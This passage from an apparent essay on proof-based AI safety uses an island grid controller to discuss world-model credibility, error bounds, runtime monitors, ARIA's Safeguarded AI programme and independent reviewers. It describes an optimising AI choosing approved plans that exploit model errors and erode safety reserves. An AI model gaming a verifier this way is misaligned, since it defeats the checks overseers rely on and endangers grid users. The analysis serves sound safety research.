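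The objection that proofs take too much labor, for decades the obvious one to proving AI systems safe, is now much weaker. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years.

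These proofs have limits too. Some show only that test programs built from a library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size. The world model is unusually easy to get right, though, because it is mainly the set of rules that a processor follows. The processor's designers have written those rules down, but nobody has done the same for the island's grid.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) say in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, specifications and models become the bottleneck. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in the remaining work being difficult, but other researchers have found the same thing. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying the plans of AI agents, found that automatic translations from ordinary language into formal logic are usually grammatical but often have the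 wrong meaning. A translator might turn "must never fall below 49 Hz" into "must not stay below 49 Hz". The verifier could then prove a plan safe even though the plan lets the frequency dip briefly to 48 Hz.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists both the soundness of the proof and the match between the verified model and the real system among the qualities of good formal evidence. AI has made soundness much easier to establish, but checking the match still requires measurements. For the island, that means waiting for generators to fail or switching them off on purpose.

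### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of the proposal was supposed to be Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. David Dalrymple, the proposal's first author, designed the programme. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees in settings such as power grids. Dalrymple hoped this would build agreement that people should use powerful AI only through "gatekeepers" that provide such guarantees.

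The programme has since cancelled the strand that would have trained specialised AI systems. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have the necessary skills anyway. The £18 million set aside for that strand went to software tools for modelling and proof.

Ammann then took over as director and published a new plan, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. In it, Ammann considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before and makes cybersecurity the first application. According to the programme's web page, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA has dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, though the first-round projects will run to completion. It is now spending £22 million on eight projects that use AI to help prove software and hardware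 secure. The programme ends in late 2027.

The change is sensible because cybersecurity is urgent and the tools work there. But it moves the programme towards problems with the simplest world models, so it will probably produce less evidence about how to establish that a model of a physical system is credible. Ammann recognises in the new plan that as proofs multiply, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, and the plan funds research into ways for people to audit them. Power grids remain on its list of possible later applications.

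### A graded table for the island

No published scheme appears to grade the credibility of a world model for use in such proofs. The table below is an invented example of one for the island's battery controller. It uses the PCMM's four levels and adds the level a certifier might demand.

| Element and question | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scope:** which events and conditions does the model cover? | No list | The team's own list | A ranked list made with the grid's engineers, and stated limits on use | The same, after outsiders have searched for missing events | 3 |
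| **Error bounds:** how wrong could the model be? | No estimate | Typical error on past data | Largest likely error, with a confidence level, for some outputs in the specification | The same for all those outputs, throughout the stated limits, checked on new data | 3 |
| **Conditions the AI creates:** does the model hold there? | Records of human operation only | Simulations of the AI's plans | Trials in which the AI suggests and operators decide | Staged trials on the real grid, up to the stated limits | 3 |
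| **People:** how does the model treat consumers and operators? | Average behaviour | Variation seen in past records | A range that includes rare behaviour, with a proof that holds for all of it | The same, plus trials of how operators react to the AI | 2 |
| **Installed system:** is it the one in the proof? | Assumed | Checked on paper | Software and hardware inspected once | Inspected again after every change | 3 |
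| **Monitoring and backup:** what happens if the model is wrong? | Nothing | An alarm sounds | A simple backup controller takes over | Proof and trials that the backup can recover from any state the monitor allows | 3 |

Level 2 also requires a review by people outside the team. Level 3 requires reviewers from outside the company, who repeat some of the tests and choose others themselves.

The required level for people is only 2 because the battery acts within a second, too fast for operators to interfere, and because the unpredictable habits of thousands of households largely cancel out.

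Suppose the team has three years of records, a good list of events and a finished proof. It might score 2 for scope, 1 for error bounds, 0 for the conditions that the AI creates, 2 for people, 2 for the installed system and 3 for backup. The table shows the certifier that nobody has measured how wrong the model could be or tested it under the AI's own decisions, which the proof alone would not reveal.

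A certifier can also adjust the required levels to the consequences, as ASME's V&V 40 standard does for medical devices. If the AI only suggested settings to an operator who could reject them, level 1 or 2 might be enough in most rows. The first row also requires the team to list what could go wrong, as Hatfield-Dodds wanted.

The table is more useful for refusing a certificate than for granting one. A score of 0 reliably marks something that nobody has checked. But no published study has shown that models with higher scores on such tables make more accurate predictions, so six scores of 3 would not establish that the island is safe.

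### A level is not an error bound

A verifier can't use a score of 2 for anything. It needs a quantity, such as the range for E, or the probability that the model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for using the second. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, and a plan is proved safe in the model for n steps, then:

probability that the plan is safe in reality ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ

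A controller that makes a decision every minute takes 1,440 steps a day. The formula guarantees only a 24% chance of a safe day if ε is one in a thousand, but 99.9% if ε is one in a million. A model with either value could score 3 for error bounds, because the level describes how carefully the team estimated the error, not the error's size.

The levels are only ordinal, so a certifier couldn't fix this by declaring that level 2 means one in a thousand and level 3 means one in a million.

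The team could instead estimate ε from data. If it compares the model with the grid in N independent trials and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that ε is below about 3/N. To show with that confidence that the model goes wrong less than once in ten years, it would need 30 years of error-free records. Dalrymple and colleagues write, a little optimistically, that a self-driving car that completes a million safe miles probably fails less than once per million miles. A car with exactly that failure rate would still have a 37% chance of driving a million miles without a failure.

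Thirty years of records might not be enough either, because readings taken a minute apart on a calm afternoon are hardly independent, and the events that matter, such as generator failures, may happen only a few times a year.

Engineers can bound the error better with physics than by counting. They know why the frequency falls, and they can calculate E from the list of running generators. The error bound then depends on a few quantities they can measure, rather than on decades of favourable results. This favours the more readable models on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale, because nobody can analyse a black-box simulator part by part in this way.

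A certifier could still use a score to decide which numbers to accept. The team would propose "E is at least 150", reviewers would grade the evidence for it, and the verifier could use the figure only if the evidence reached level 3. The score would never enter the calculation, so its lack of units would not matter.

### Monitoring the model while it is in use

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest another way to cope with an uncertain model, which is to verify a plan for only a short period and then verify again. With ε at one in a thousand, a ten-minute plan has a 99% probability of being safe. But a day contains 144 such plans, and the risk over the day is the same as before unless something catches the model's errors between plans.

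A runtime monitor compares the model's predictions with what actually happens and hands control to a simpler backup controller if they differ. Ammann's reply describes a design in which the verifier only has to prove that, for the next two steps or so, the backup could still bring the system back to safety. If it can't prove this, the backup takes over straight away. The verifier never has to prove that the AI's long-term plan is safe.

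In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds wrote that planning for monitoring makes sense, but that nobody who really had a guarantee would need it. This is a fair objection to the word "guarantee" but not to the design, because the proof depends on the model being accurate, and monitoring lets the operator find out when it isn't.

Monitors have limits too. On the sunny island, the frequency takes 0.8 seconds to fall from 50 to 49 Hz, so a monitor that needs a second to detect the problem would be too late. The backup also depends on a model, even if a simpler one. Stopping is not always safe either, since a grid controller that rejects every plan leaves the island without power. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* found that monitoring was the most mature approach and the only one with demonstrated commercial use, but that its guarantees cover only one or a few steps. The survey also describes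 a study in which blocking most of an agent's unsafe actions did not reliably make it finish its tasks safely.

### Plans that leave the tested range

An AI system that searches for the best plan may end up choosing conditions because the model is wrong there. The PCMM's developers didn't face this problem. The heated slab's temperature had no effect on which heating rates anyone applied to it.

Suppose the island's AI also decides which generators run and aims to save fuel. It can do this by switching off more of them at midday, but that lowers E. Human operators never let E drop below 200, so the records contain no lower values, and the team set the model's limit at 150 to leave a margin. If the AI's plan takes E down to 100, the frequency falls to 48.5 Hz even with a battery that responds in 0.6 seconds.

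Searching through many plans makes this worse. Suppose errors in the model lead the verifier to approve one unsafe plan for every thousand plans picked at random. If the AI compares 10,000 plans, the verifier will approve about ten unsafe ones. These may well be the cheapest, because they save money on the reserves that keep a grid safe. The AI picks the cheapest approved plan, so the chance that its choice is unsafe could be close to 100%, not 0.1%. An ε measured while human operators ran the grid would be far too low.

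Dalrymple and colleagues warn of the same effect in specifications. A convenient stand-in for "harm" may track real harm well until a powerful system optimises against it. They cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

As a remedy for models based on physics, they also suggest adding a requirement to the specification that the system stay where the theory is known to be accurate. On the island, the verifier would reject any plan that takes E below 150. This may be the best use of a credibility assessment here, since the verifier would enforce the limits recorded in the scope row. The island would lose some fuel savings, which the operator could recover by paying for trials at lower values of E.

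The remedy is incomplete because a plan can stay within every limit and still be unlike anything anyone has tested. E might be low, the battery nearly empty and demand near its peak, each within its limits but never before all at the same time. A team could run staged trials of only a few such combinations, so the reviewers should choose them based on what the AI's plans do.

### Open-ended settings and human behaviour

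Grid engineers can list nearly everything that matters to a grid. Dalrymple and colleagues also want to apply their method to household robots, medical diagnosis and the climate, where nobody could make a complete list. A ranked table of phenomena for a chatbot would have to cover everything people might do with its answers.

The sharpest published dispute is over machines that make DNA. Some supporters of the approach want proof that such a machine can't produce anything dangerous. Dickson replies that predicting how a new virus affects people would require simulating years of activity in a whole human body. In 2022, simulating 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell was a leading result. Hatfield-Dodds thinks the proposal would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

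Ammann answers that safety requires a much easier prediction. It would be enough to reject every sequence that might give the virus a protein that could help it enter a human cell. This would also block some useful gene therapies. The check is an example of accepting a cruder model to get a sounder one, but Ammann admits that it is still too hard for now. It would also miss DNA that does harm in other ways, such as by making bacteria resistant to drugs, so the scope row would remain a problem.

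Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and accurate. They suggest that the model instead list everything a person might do, and that the proof hold for all of it. Covering more behaviour can mean restricting the AI system more. Suppose a warehouse robot travels at 1.5 metres per second, needs a second to stop, and must be stationary before anyone reaches it. If people may walk towards it at up to 2 metres per second, it has to brake whenever someone comes within 3.5 metres. If they may also run at 6 metres per second, the distance is 7.5 metres, and in a busy warehouse the robot would hardly move.

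A person's speed at least has a physical limit, but another commenter on Ammann's reply asked how anyone could build a similar list for human psychology, to prove that an AI system won't manipulate people. In the reply, Ammann concedes that the approach doesn't suit chatbots or problems that depend on what particular individuals do, and recommends it for grids, supply chains and other areas that scientists understand well.

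Hatfield-Dodds complains that supporters cite the dangers of general AI to show that guarantees matter, but cite narrow, well-understood systems to show that guarantees are possible. A graded table would at least show the difference between the two kinds of system. A chatbot's world model might never score above level 1 for scope, and a certifier who required level 3 would have to reject it.

### Who would review the model

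The required levels in the illustrative table depend on outside reviewers, and AI companies have only recently begun to give such reviewers inside access. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, now have access similar to that of Anthropic employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

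This is more independence than most PCMM assessments have had, since Sandia's project teams usually scored themselves. These organisations specialise in the behaviour and inner workings of AI models, so they could search for plans that exploit errors in the island's world model. But they would need grid engineers to judge whether E can fall below 150, and formal methods specialists to check that the specification means what its writers intended. The agreed scope would also have to include the measurements behind the model, because nobody could grade the error bounds without them.

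Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside banks, but those examiners work for a regulator that can restrict or close a bank, while METR can only publish what it finds. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a British House of Commons report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists independent verification of safety claims and a power to stop AI systems among the gaps in regulation. The island is better placed in this respect because the grid's operator can refuse to connect the controller.

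AI could do some of the reviewing, for example by suggesting events that the team forgot. But no program can confirm that a world model has left nothing out, so using one requires more trust in whoever wrote it than using a proof, where a small program can catch the faults. Ammann therefore wants AI to help experts write world models but not to take over the work.

Reviewers also have to establish that the proof applies to the actual equipment. Dickson argues that this would take repeated physical inspections, because a proof can't reveal a hidden backdoor or a manufacturing defect. Ammann suggests attaching a cryptographic signature that ties each proof to one system, but agrees that people would still have to trust the hardware. Inspecting the controller would not be enough on the island, where a new solar farm can change E without anyone touching the battery or its software, so the certificate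 should lapse whenever someone connects one.
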